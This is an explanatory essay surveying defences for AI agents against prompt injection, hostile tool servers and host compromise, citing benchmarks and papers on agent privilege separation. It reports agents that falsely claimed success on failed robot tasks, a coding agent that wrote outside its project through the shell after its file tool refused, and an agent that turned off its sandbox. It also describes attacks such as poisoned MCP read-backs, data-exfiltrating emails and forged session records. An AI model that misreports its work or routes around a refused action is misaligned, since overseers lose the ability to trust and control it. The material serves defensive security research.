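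The agent in the flight-booking task could have looked at the page but didn't. Agents that receive camera images also fail to look when they could. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave two leading agents control of robot arms for 30 simulated tasks, such as building a house from a picture. One agent used Claude Opus 5.5 and the other used GPT-6 Astra. Both could request new images at any time, and each had to decide for itself when it had finished.

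When they failed, the Claude agent still claimed success 82% of the time and the GPT agent 71%. Of all their claims of success, 26% of the Claude agent's and 22% of the GPT agent's were false. The agents often had evidence of the failure. In a later analysis of 23 of the tasks, a fresh copy of a model looked only at the last images the agent had received before a false claim. It recognised the failure in 70% of the Claude agent's cases and 81% of the GPT agent's. The Claude agent had made 70% of these false claims without looking again, and the GPT agent 92%.

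The study used robot arms, so its rates may not apply to desktop agents. The fresh model's results also do not show how often it would reject a completed task. Still, the study suggests that a screenshot alone is unlikely to stop a desktop agent from falsely reporting success, because the agent must also look at it at the right moment and judge it without assuming that its plan worked.

Bai and colleagues also tried automatic checks after each grasp and placement. The agents claimed success in 14 of 16 failed runs without these checks and in 13 of 16 with them. When the system also retried failed movements, the agents claimed success in 15 of 20. These samples are too small to show a clear effect, and the checks did not raise the share of tasks completed. A task can fail even when each movement succeeds, just as an agent can move a meeting correctly but not tell the attendees.

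### When the application itself is hostile

A read-back helps catch mistakes because a faulty tool's errors are unlikely to be consistent, but a hostile tool can defeat it by returning consistent false answers. If an attacker controls the calendar's MCP server and the agent program asks it to move a meeting from ten to two o'clock, the server can leave the meeting at ten, return "updated", and then return two o'clock for the read-back.

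A server may return correct results for months and then start returning corrupted ones. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) studies servers that change in this way. An attacker might take over a legitimate server after the user has approved it, or its supplier might add hidden code in an update. Tests before installation can't detect the change because it hasn't happened yet. The corrupted results can also look ordinary. One of the malicious servers in *MCPShield* (2026) shifts the numbers it returns, such as a temperature, by a constant amount.

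The evidence form and the tool-output monitor would both accept a false value returned by a server. The agent would cite the server's reply in the form, and the monitor would find the value in a tool output, which it counts as support. A measure-first rule would also fail if the measurement came from the same server.

The check therefore needs a source that the suspect application does not control. How far away that source has to be depends on what the attacker controls:

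- *Only a remote MCP server.* The agent program can query the calendar service directly, with a separate login that the server has never held.
- *A local server that runs with the user's full permissions.* The server may be able to change files and programs that a second check on the same computer would use. The user's phone or another computer is a safer place to look.
- *The calendar service itself.* Every copy that comes from the service is suspect. The attendees can still confirm that they received an invitation for two o'clock, since their own mail providers hold it.

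Two tools with different names may still rely on the same source. If a desktop calendar and a phone calendar both copy their data from one service, checking them can expose a false report from an MCP server but not false data from the service itself.

A read-back is also outside text. If the planner reads a calendar event's whole description to check its time, it also reads any instructions an attacker has written there. Ordinary code can prevent this by extracting the identifier, start time and attendee addresses, comparing them with the expected values, and passing the planner only "match", "mismatch" or "unknown".

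## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Developers can keep outside text away from the planner for a whole task, not only during a read-back, by splitting the work between two models. One model reads the outside text but has no tools that could do harm, while the planner has those tools and never sees the text.

A simpler scheme keeps one model and separates reading from acting in time. The agent program withdraws the tools that could do harm as soon as the planner reads outside text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a machine-checked proof that, in a formal model of agents, injected instructions can then reveal only what the planned task could have revealed anyway. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the program never gives the tools back. But the agent in the meetings example has to read the supplier's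 message before answering it, so it would lose its mail tool before it could reply.

### The Dual LLM pattern

The division into two models goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). The "privileged" model, called the planner here, takes the user's instructions and can use tools. The "quarantined" model, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes data between them.

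The reader's output can repeat an attacker's instructions, so the planner must not see that output either. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the planner requests the email, and the controller stores it under the name $VAR1. The planner then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The reader writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. Finally, the planner tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. The planner can pass these names around but can't see what is stored under them.

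Willison allows one exception. If the reader has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it on.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes agents harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets text through to the planner undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to mislead the user, for example by persuading her to paste scrambled private data into the attacker's website.

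### CaMeL and the fixed plan

A value hidden from the planner can still be wrong. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that Google DeepMind's researchers made this point when they introduced CaMeL, which builds on the Dual LLM pattern. In their example, a user asks her agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address. The planner can't see the address, so it sends the document to the attacker.

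In CaMeL, the planner uses only the user's request to write its plan as code in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the code and records which sources each value came from. A rule for the mail tool can then allow messages to trusted recipients and require the user's approval for any others.

Suppose the user in the meetings example asks her agent to accept the supplier's new time if she is free then. An agent of this kind could proceed as follows:

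1. *The planner writes the plan.* The program will fetch the supplier's latest message, extract the proposed time and look for a clash in the calendar. If there is none, it will email an acceptance to the address in the user's contacts.
2. *The program fetches the message.* It stores the text under a name and labels it as coming from the supplier.
3. *The reader extracts the time.* The program accepts only a date and time as an answer, and gives the answer the same label.
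4. *Ordinary code checks the calendar.* It compares the proposed time with the start and end of each event.
5. *The program checks the labels and sends the email.* The recipient came from the user's contacts, so the rule allows the call. The time came from the supplier, which the rule allows in the body of a message.

If the supplier's message also asks for the budget file, the agent won't send it, because the reader can't open the file and can only return a time, and the plan has no step that attaches anything. The supplier can still influence which time the reader returns, and so whether the agent accepts.

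*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes how the two defences complement each other. The separation stops an attacker from controlling which steps the agent takes, and the labels stop the attacker's data from reaching sensitive places.

Dongol illustrates a benefit and a drawback of labels with an agent that reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email. The reader uses both to write a reply for the agent to send to the attacker. Without labels, the reply can quote the notes. With CaMeL-style labels, the program treats anything the reader writes after seeing the notes as private and refuses to send it, even if it reveals nothing from the notes.

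Labels can also miss a leak. If the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the reader's answer, either message passes the check because both are public constants. An attacker who controls the answer can still learn one fact from the notes this way. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol did not model that mode.

### Labels in a plan that can change

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner revise its plan as results come in. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If the budget notes are open to the user and a colleague, and the supplier's message to the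 user and the supplier, a text that draws on both is open only to the user:

{user, colleague} ∩ {user, supplier} = {user}

The program checks these labels before each tool call. One rule permits an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read it. The rules can differ for each part of a call. For example, the rules for a mail tool might require a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, but accept untrusted text in the message.

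If the planner reads a single untrusted email, everything it produces afterwards becomes untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces any result that would have this effect with a variable name, and leaves other results visible. When the planner needs a fact from a hidden result, it can have an isolated reader extract it in a fixed format. A rule may let a yes-or-no answer influence an action, since it carries at most one bit of information, but would normally not allow this for free text, which can carry a whole instruction.

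How much this separation limits the agent depends on the task. The agent can forward the user's three latest emails to a colleague without the planner reading them, but it can't complete the jobs due today on her to-do list unless the planner is told what they are.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with hostile text planted in tool results. FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced suitable rules, but attacks succeeded when the rules were off. With the rules on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the rules off, its extra components reduced task completion by 6.3%.

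The loss is larger when compared with an agent under no rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% on AgentDojo. Its system, Prudentia, adds to FIDES by telling the planner about the rules and labels in advance and making it justify opening a hidden value. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES.

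Kolluri and colleagues also applied the idea to an accessibility tree, in a browser test on copies of GitLab and Reddit. The program substituted names for everything the sites' users had posted and left the sites' own buttons and fields readable. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. The test was easy because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading what anyone had written.

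The program also had to distinguish the site's own elements from those that came from its users. A desktop accessibility tree doesn't normally record where an element came from, and a hostile developer can write an application's button labels too. FIDES and Prudentia also trust tool descriptions, so neither addresses the poisoned descriptions in the MSB benchmark.

### The OpenClaw experiment

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a looser division, in which the acting model reads a summary of the outside text. They had OpenClaw, the agent from the source-code audit, process a user's emails, some of which contained instructions meant to make it send an unauthorised message.

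The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge by Microsoft that had collected 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao took the 41,173 that had succeeded in the challenge's first phase and removed duplicates, which left 22,899. They ran these against a single OpenClaw agent using the model gpt-5-mini, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They then tried those 649 on three defended versions of the agent.

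In the two-agent versions, the reader could only store a summary. The actor could fetch the summary, send mail and store a result, but it never received the original email. In the versions with structured output, the summary was a JSON object with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items.

| Version | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
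| One agent, structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, no structured output | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured output | 0 | 0% |

Structured output alone was weakest against attempts to steal budget figures, where 49 of 173 attacks succeeded. Both two-agent versions stopped all 173.

The first row is 100% because Cheng and Tsao selected only attacks that had succeeded against the single agent. A model can respond differently to the same text, so some of the 649 might have failed on a second try even without a defence. The paper reports no second run of the single agent, so the defences may look somewhat more effective than they were. The researchers also didn't run the other 22,250 attacks against the defended versions. An email that failed to manipulate the single agent could, in principle, produce a summary that manipulates the actor.

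Even so, the drop from 92 successes to 2 is far too large to be chance, and separating the agents clearly helped more than formatting did. The further drop from 2 to 0 could easily be chance. With no successes in 649 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

The experiment used attacks written for the original challenge, so nobody had tried to defeat the two-agent design by writing an email that would survive summarising and then get a second model to act on it. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge this gap, which matters because injected content still reached 63.7% of the reader's summaries in the full design.

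A checker searched each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases. In the experiment it only recorded what it found and let every summary through. When a summary contained injected content, the actor therefore received it but didn't act on it. Cheng and Tsao's claim that their defence works regardless of how the model behaves is true only of the reader, which has no tool for sending mail. The actor has such a tool and reads free text that an attacker can influence. The Dual LLM pattern would keep that text away from the actor.

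The paper doesn't report how well the divided agent did its ordinary work. In three of the four scenarios, the agent only had to summarize the emails or answer a question about them, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that has to reply to emails.

### Injected instructions and injected data

An attacker can also succeed without giving the agent any instructions. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from data injection, in which the attacker supplies false or harmful content and the agent uses it as if it were legitimate.

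For example, a user might ask her agent to email a news summary to a friend. If one article contains a link to a fraudulent site, the link may end up in her email. Or she might ask the agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. If the agent finds a fake guide that installs malicious software, it follows that guide because she told it to. The attacker's data fills in part of an action the user wanted in the first case, but determines what the agent does next in the second.

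Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) divides the agent into a trusted part with full access and an untrusted part with little or none. The trusted part refers to outside text by names such as #DATA0. If it uses one of these names in an action that the untrusted part may not take, PFI shows the user the content, its source and its destination, and asks for approval. PFI also asks before the trusted part follows instructions in outside text, such as the installation guide.

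An agent can resist most injected instructions and still often fall for injected data. In Kim and colleagues' modified version of AgentDojo, an ordinary agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell for injected instructions in 12% of tasks and for injected data in 38%. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better on both.

Kim and colleagues recorded no successful attacks of either kind against PFI, but they counted every warning as a blocked attack because the user could refuse. Users would have seen about 1.5 warnings per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 if the agent had asked before every tool call. If a user approved a harmful action out of habit, the attack would succeed.

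PFI completed 62% of the AgentDojo tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 81%. PFI also took 63% longer and used 91% more text. On 19 command-line tasks, it took about three times as long. Most of the extra failures came from the trusted part mishandling the names or asking the untrusted part poor questions.

The protection also depends on which sources the user trusts. In one of the paper's examples, the user has marked her calendar as trusted, so its contents go straight to the trusted part. With that setting, the calendar event in LayerX's attack would have reached the model that has full access.

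### Long tasks that need feedback

A fixed plan works badly when each step depends on the result of the last. An agent that repairs software, for instance, runs a test, reads the error and revises its diagnosis. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets the reading model send the acting model short hints along the way. The reader, called the Explore Agent, sees both the outside text and everything the acting model has done so far, so it has to supply only what the acting model needs for its next step. The program limits each hint to 100 or 200 characters, and a second check blocks hints that look like prompt injection.

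Twin Agent was tested on 232 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent has to fix a reported bug. The bug reports also contained planted instructions to create or delete a file. An ordinary agent with GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed the planted instruction in 97% of cases. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and never followed it.

A strictly separated agent fixed no bugs, but this result is weak evidence about Willison's Dual LLM pattern. The acting model couldn't read the bug report and received nothing from the reading model, so it had no information about what to fix. Willison's pattern would at least have let the reading model pass on answers from predefined categories.

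The table compares the drawbacks that the two papers measured. The models and tasks differ, so only the two AgentDojo rows from Hu and colleagues are directly comparable. Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL fewer attempts than its default, which lowered its result from the roughly 35% in its original paper.

| Defence and test | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, with defence | Attack success, ordinary agent | Attack success, with defence |
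|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI, modified AgentDojo | 81.4% | 61.9% | 81.4% | 0% |
| PFI, command line | 89.5% | 68.4% | 100% | 0% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Twin Agent, AgentDojo | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Twin Agent, SWE-bench Lite | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |

Twin Agent completed 66.7% of the messaging tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 90.5% for the ordinary agent. Its average on the benchmark does not show this loss because it made up for it in travel and banking. On the programming tasks, it cost about twice as much to run.

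Unlike Cheng and Tsao, Hu and colleagues also tried an attack designed for their own defence. They used a model to write and repeatedly improve short hostile hints, then planted text in the bug reports telling the reader to copy a hint word for word. In a separate test, the reader copied it every time. In full tasks, the acting model carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). When they reran each of those 11 cases five times, the attack failed every time, which suggests that its earlier success was partly random. An attacker who can file many bug reports could still succeed by chance.

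A command that deletes a folder fits easily into 100 characters, so Twin Agent's security depends on the assumption that a hint this short will rarely both pass the check and cause a strong model to follow it. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they found that longer hints made both tasks and attacks succeed more often.

In the programming test, the acting model could also read the code and the output of its own commands directly, because only the bug report counted as untrusted. On a personal computer, a command can print the contents of a downloaded file, so its output may need to be treated as untrusted, like an email.

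### The six routes after separation

In the meetings example, outside text could come from the calendar or the mail and influence any of three harmful actions, which made six routes. Suppose the developer now gives each source its own reader. The calendar reader passes the planner only times and attendee identifiers. The mail reader writes a free-text summary, which goes only to a separate model that sends mail.

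| Source | Sending mail | Writing a file | Running a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Times and identifiers | Times and identifiers | Times and identifiers |
| Mail | Free text | Nothing | Nothing |

Only one of the original six routes still carries free text. The three calendar routes now carry only values in a fixed format. A start time tomorrow, to the nearest quarter of an hour, is one of 96 possible values, so it can't contain a sentence. The event in LayerX's attack could no longer carry an instruction to the planner to download and run code.

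The calendar reader can be plain code, since a calendar stores times and attendees in separate fields. It should identify each attendee by a number that the program looks up in the user's contacts. An email address would be riskier, because its owner can often choose the words in it.

The number of free-text routes also depends on what the mail-sending model may send back. If it reports to the planner in its own words, an attacker's text can reach files and commands through the planner. A fixed reply such as "sent" or "failed" prevents that. A hostile email could still change what the agent writes through the remaining free-text route. The plan can fix the recipient, and the planner can withhold the budget notes so that the model cannot quote them.

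This protection makes the agent less helpful. The planner can detect that two meetings clash at ten o'clock, but without their titles it can't identify one of them as the budget review, so it would have to ask the user which meeting matters more.

A false meeting time would still get through. Suppose an outsider sends the user an invitation for two o'clock tomorrow, and her calendar adds it automatically. The calendar reader correctly passes on a start time of 14:00, an end time of 15:00 and an identifier. All three are valid, and none contains an instruction. The planner then treats the user as busy and has the mail-sending model decline the supplier's offer of a call.

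Dongol describes the same limit formally. The division prevents an injected call, but not a wrong answer that the plan then uses. A label could mark an invitation's time as untrusted, but a genuine invitation from an outsider would have the same label. If the program refused every action that depended on such a time, the agent could hardly manage a calendar. The user could instead let invitations from known colleagues count as busy time and decide about the others herself. If a colleague's invitation had the wrong time, the program would need another source, such as the other attendees, to find the error.

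## Giving each executor its own limits on the host

Using separate readers limits which text each model receives, but not what a program can do on the computer. In the divided agent, the planner never passes the budget notes to the mail reader, but the mail reader's process can still open them on the disk if it runs under the user's account. An attacker who gets code to run inside that process, through a programming flaw or a hostile package, can then take the notes without going through the planner.

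Operating systems base most permissions on the account, so programs run by the same user can normally read and change the same files, including each other's settings and saved logins. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Under all three, a process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user. Local MCP servers often take their keys from these variables, so a hostile calendar server could read the mail server's key.

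### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely, once had a similar problem. Its server needs a lot of authority to check passwords and start sessions for any user, but it also has to interpret data from strangers who haven't logged in yet. When one process did both jobs, an error in handling that data could give a stranger control of the whole computer.

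*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes a solution that splits the server into two processes. A child process handles the stranger's data under an account with almost no rights and can access only an empty folder. The other process, the monitor, keeps the server's full rights. When the child needs a password check or a signature made with the server's secret key, it sends a request to the monitor. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, each only at the right stage of the login. After a successful login, a new process runs the session with the rights of the user who logged in.

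An attacker who exploits an error in the child gains control of a process that can't open the server's files or read its key. The attacker can still send the monitor any request on the list, and can look for flaws in the monitor or the operating system. The monitor therefore has to be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

### The same division for an agent

In an agent, each executor can have its own process and account, like OpenSSH's child. A broker, which is a small program without a language model, can take the monitor's place. It starts the executors and carries every message between them and the planner. Each executor gets four kinds of limit:

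- *Account.* The mail reader runs as one user of the operating system and the file executor as another, so neither can open the other's private files or inspect its processes.
- *Credentials.* Each executor has only the login it needs, with the narrowest scope the service offers. The calendar reader's token lets it read events but not change them.
- *Files.* The file executor can open the folder with the budget notes and no other part of the user's disk.
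- *Network.* The calendar reader can connect only to the calendar service, and the file executor can't connect to anything.

The broker can also keep the most dangerous credentials itself, as OpenSSH's monitor keeps the secret key. Suppose the planner decides to accept the supplier's offer. The mail-sending executor writes the message and hands it to the broker, which takes the supplier's address from the user's contacts and sends it from her work account. Because the executor never holds the mail login, an attacker who controls the executor can change the wording but not the recipient.

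OpenSSH's requests are easier to check than an agent's. OpenSSH's monitor can verify that a signature request has the right form and comes at the right moment. An agent's broker can verify that a start time is a valid time, but it can't tell whether a summary accurately reflects an email. Process limits contain hostile code but don't stop hostile text in a permitted message, so the agent still needs separate readers.

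Separate accounts also suit some executors better than others. A program that calls the calendar service or works on files can run under any account, but one that clicks buttons in the user's open windows has to work inside her desktop session with her permissions, as UFO2's AppAgents do.

### IsolateGPT's isolated applications

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that runs each application in its own process, with its own language model and memory. A central "hub" receives the user's request and chooses the applications, which can't contact each other directly. If the mail application needs a document, it requests a function to retrieve it from the hub, and the hub returns the format for the request. The code that carries the messages contains no language model. It drops malformed requests and asks the user for permission before it connects two applications.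 The user also has to approve any irreversible action, such as sending an email.

The researchers ran 1,598 attacks against this agent and against a version without isolation. The attacks tried to make one application misuse another, or to steal data from an application or from the agent's memory. 20.2% succeeded without isolation, while 7.6% led to a permission request with isolation, and each request included a warning.

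Each attack in the 7.6% still needed the user's approval, and the test did not measure how people would answer, so the figure is not an attack success rate. The test also included only attacks, so it did not measure how often the same warning would appear on legitimate requests.

In a demonstration that closely resembles the running example, a hostile email told the agent to copy a sensitive document out of the user's Google Drive, send it to the attacker, and delete both the incoming and outgoing messages. The agent without isolation did all of this. In IsolateGPT, the mail application had to ask for access to the drive, so the user saw a request she had no reason to expect.

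Isolation also helped when nobody was attacking. A user told a medical application about her heart surgery while booking an appointment, and later asked a travel application for a flight. Without isolation, the agent passed her medical history to the travel application, whose description vaguely called for any personal information on record. IsolateGPT prompted her for permission before sharing the data. If she refused, she had to type in the details the airline needed.

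The two versions scored the same on ordinary tasks, and both gave correct final answers on 95% of those that required several applications to work together. Much of the extra work falls to the user, who has to answer the requests and sometimes enter data twice. Wu and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within one application. If a hostile email takes over the mail application, isolation protects the drive but not the rest of the mailbox.

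### ACE and the channel that isolation leaves open

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on IsolateGPT through a channel it permits. The hub passes each application's answer to a model that chooses the next step. In the paper's example, a user compares fares from two ride services, one of them malicious. Instead of a fare, the malicious service returned an instruction to report an inflated price for its competitor, and the hub's model followed the instruction. In another attack, a false claim that all fare calculators were compromised made the hub stop before calling the second service. An instruction in the malicious service's description also made the hub leave out the competitor.

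None of these attacks had to break into the competitor's process. Wu and colleagues had tried a similar fare attack and found that isolation stopped it, so an attack's success seems to depend on how the attacker delivers the instruction.

Like CaMeL, ACE writes its plan as a short program from the user's request alone, which prevents these attacks. The program is made of generic functions, such as "load document" and "summarise text", because the model that writes it has no information about which applications the user has installed. A second stage matches each function to an application and evaluates each pair separately, so one application's description can't cause another to be excluded. ACE also checks the program for forbidden flows, such as bank details going into an email, but this works only if the user has labelled her data correctly.

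If several combinations of applications would work, ACE looks at the permissions each combination needs. It prefers one combination to another if its permissions are a strict subset of the other's:

{files, network} ⊂ {files, network, system control}

Developers state which permissions their own applications need, so a malicious developer can still ask for broad access and get it when no competing application can do the job with less.

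A trusted program called the orchestrator, which does the same job as OpenSSH's monitor, then starts a container for each application. The operating system shows the processes in a container only chosen files and network connections. Each container starts with the tightest limits that still let its application work. The plan runs in its own container, which has no access to files and can't start applications. All messages pass through the orchestrator, which checks that each value has the expected type and stops applications that use too many resources.

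Li, Mallick and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool's reply contains hostile instructions. ACE never called the attacker's application, whichever models it used. It completed 75.2% of the users' tasks with its best pair of models, and between 47% and 68% with a single model for both planning stages. Most failures with the best pair happened before any application started, because ACE found the right application in only 82.1% of cases. Of the tasks that got past this stage, 91.7% ran correctly.

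ACE's perfect security score on InjecAgent is little evidence that its containers are secure. The attacks failed because ACE separates reading from acting, so a model can't act on an application's reply. InjecAgent tests agents against hostile text, but not against programs that try to open forbidden files or break out of a container. The benchmark therefore supports ACE's planning method, while the case for its containers rests on experience with other software.

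ACE also excludes container escapes and side channels, two ways around a container. In a container escape, a program exploits a flaw in the operating system or the container software to reach the rest of the computer. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so one kernel flaw can undo the limits on all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually harder to escape, but it needs more memory. In a side channel attack, a program learns something from indirect signs, such as how long another program takes.

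An attacker may be able to steal data through a permitted connection. An executor that can reach a mail service can send out whatever private data it holds. Even an executor that may contact only its language model's provider can leak data if an attacker can make it upload the data to the attacker's own account with that provider. The broker can reduce this risk by calling the provider on the executor's behalf with the user's key.

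### The worst harm from each executor

The table shows how these limits apply to the meetings example when an attacker has full control of one executor and the broker and operating system work correctly.

| Executor | What it needs | What it cannot reach | Worst harm if an attacker takes it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar reader | Permission to read events, connection to the calendar service | Mail, files, commands, other network addresses | Gives the planner false times, so the user misses a meeting |
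| Mail reader | Permission to read mail, connection to the mail service, a model reached through the broker | Sending mail, files, commands | Reads the whole mailbox and writes false or hostile summaries |
| Mail sender | The summary and the planner's decision | The mailbox, the mail login, files, commands | Sends the supplier a false message in the user's name |
| File executor | The folder with the budget notes | Other folders, the network, all logins | Changes or deletes the notes |
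| Shell executor, confined | A temporary folder with copies of the files for one task | The original files, the network, all logins | Damages the copies and returns false output |
| Shell executor with the user's full rights | The user's account and the network | Only what the user herself cannot reach | Steals or deletes her files, uses her saved logins and tampers with the agent |

The first five rows describe limited harm, though some of it is serious. An attacker who reads the whole mailbox may find passwords and contracts, even if they have no easy way to send them out. If the mail reader's summary can influence the mail sender, private text from the mailbox might reach the supplier.

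A shell executor that runs as the user, as in the last row, can bypass the limits in the other rows. It can open the budget notes even though the mail reader can't. It can often also read the messages that a mail program stores on the disk and use the browser's saved logins to act in the user's online accounts. If the broker or the other executors run from files that the user can edit, the shell executor can replace their programs or loosen their settings.

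Giving the mail and calendar executors separate accounts is of little use if the same agent also has an unrestricted command line. Sorting out tomorrow's meetings doesn't require any commands, so the broker doesn't need to start a shell. For a task that does require commands, such as converting files, the broker can start a shell with copies of those files and no network access. Ordinary code can then copy the results back.

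### A refused write that went through the shell

The October 2026 experiments by Li, Huang and colleagues show how far current command-line agents are from this arrangement. The researchers tested Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, all with the model gpt-6.1-sol. They ran each agent without its interactive interface, in fresh containers without internet access. They used three permission modes, which they call default, edits and bypass. Bypass removes most of the usual restrictions.

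Some runs used a script of fixed tool calls in place of the model. These runs show what the agent program allows, regardless of what a model might choose. In other runs, the real model chose the tool calls, with five runs for each combination of agent and test.

In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but a shell command could write there. The real model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs without an attacker's help, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI did not refuse the write in bypass mode. In the default and edits modes, Codex CLI's sandbox blocked the write, while Claude Code asked the user for approval.

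Network access had the same gap. The web tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address before connecting, but a shell command run by any of the three agents could reach an internal server.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool can write outside the project, bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shell can write outside the project, bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
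| Real model reached the internal server | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Real model printed another process's secret when asked | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Resumed session accepted a forged record | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The zeros in the third and fourth rows reflect how the models behaved, not a barrier. Claude Code's model never tried to reach the server, and Gemini CLI's model hid the secret after reading it. Another model, or the same model after a prompt injection, might behave differently.

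A main agent can start a sub-agent to handle part of a task in a separate context. In all 45 scripted runs, across three agents and three modes, the sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could, so using a sub-agent neither increased nor reduced authority. A developer who uses a sub-agent to read hostile mail therefore gets a separate context without a separate set of permissions.

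In Codex CLI, a sub-agent could also put a false sender's name in its report, and the parent agent could not tell the false name from a real one. Claude Code and Gemini CLI changed the text so that the false name no longer looked genuine. A broker can avoid the problem by labelling each message with the process that sent it and keeping that label outside the message.

To test forged records, the researchers added an entry to a saved session and then resumed the session. If the entry had the right format, all three agents passed it to the model as a message from the user. They ignored entries in the wrong format, so they checked a record's format but not its origin. The experiment shows that the forged text reached the model, but it does not show that the model obeyed it.

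Li, Huang and colleagues don't consider forging a record an exploit in itself, because an attacker needs write access to the user's files to do it. But an agent often has that access. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, so a single successful prompt injection could leave a false instruction from the "user" for a later session. Resuming a session did not restore its permission mode, which limits the damage if the user has gone back to a stricter mode. If the broker kept the transcript under its own account, the executors could not change it.

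The experiments support only narrow claims. An outcome seen in five out of five runs could plausibly have a true rate as low as 57%. The scripted results are firmer, but they apply to particular versions, and several of the most striking ones concern bypass mode, which users have to choose. Two of the three agents ran with another company's model, so they may behave differently in normal use. The study tested whether limits held and did not measure how often a real attack would succeed.

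### Why the limit has to apply to the process

A check inside a tool covers only the calls that go through that tool. There are many ways to delete a file, including the command "rm", a line of Python, and a program the agent has just written. A filter that recognises "rm" will miss the Python version. All of these methods go through the operating system to delete the file, so a limit there applies to all of them. If the limit also covers every program the process starts, the agent can't escape it by launching something else.

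Li, Huang and colleagues explain this with James Anderson's 1972 test for security mechanisms. Every access must go through the mechanism, the program it controls must not be able to change it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify. An instruction in the model's prompt to stay in one folder fails all three parts of the test. Gemini CLI's file tool fails the first, because the shell can also write files. A well-designed sandbox on the host can pass all three.

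The agent must also be unable to turn off the sandbox, which the Cursor agent did when its command failed. In bypass mode, all three command-line agents could edit their own settings files, though the researchers did not test whether the new settings took effect. The broker should therefore set the limits before the executor starts and keep them in files that the executor can't write to. A sandbox doesn't replace a policy gate, because it doesn't check whether the user wanted a permitted action. The next section gives measurements of the two working together.

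### One sandbox around the whole agent

Putting the whole agent in one sandbox is simpler than confining each executor. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four agents that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with restrictions on files and network traffic. IronClaw was written with security as a main goal and runs many of its tools in a sandbox. Nanobot is deliberately small, and the researchers turned on its optional sandbox.

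Each agent was tested with up to 16 attacks, delivered either through a malicious add-on or through messages from a person allowed to contact it. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table leaves out four attacks that tested how the agents run tools and keep logs.

| What the attack tried to cross | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
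| Protection of the agent's own code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Separation between add-ons, sessions and users | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

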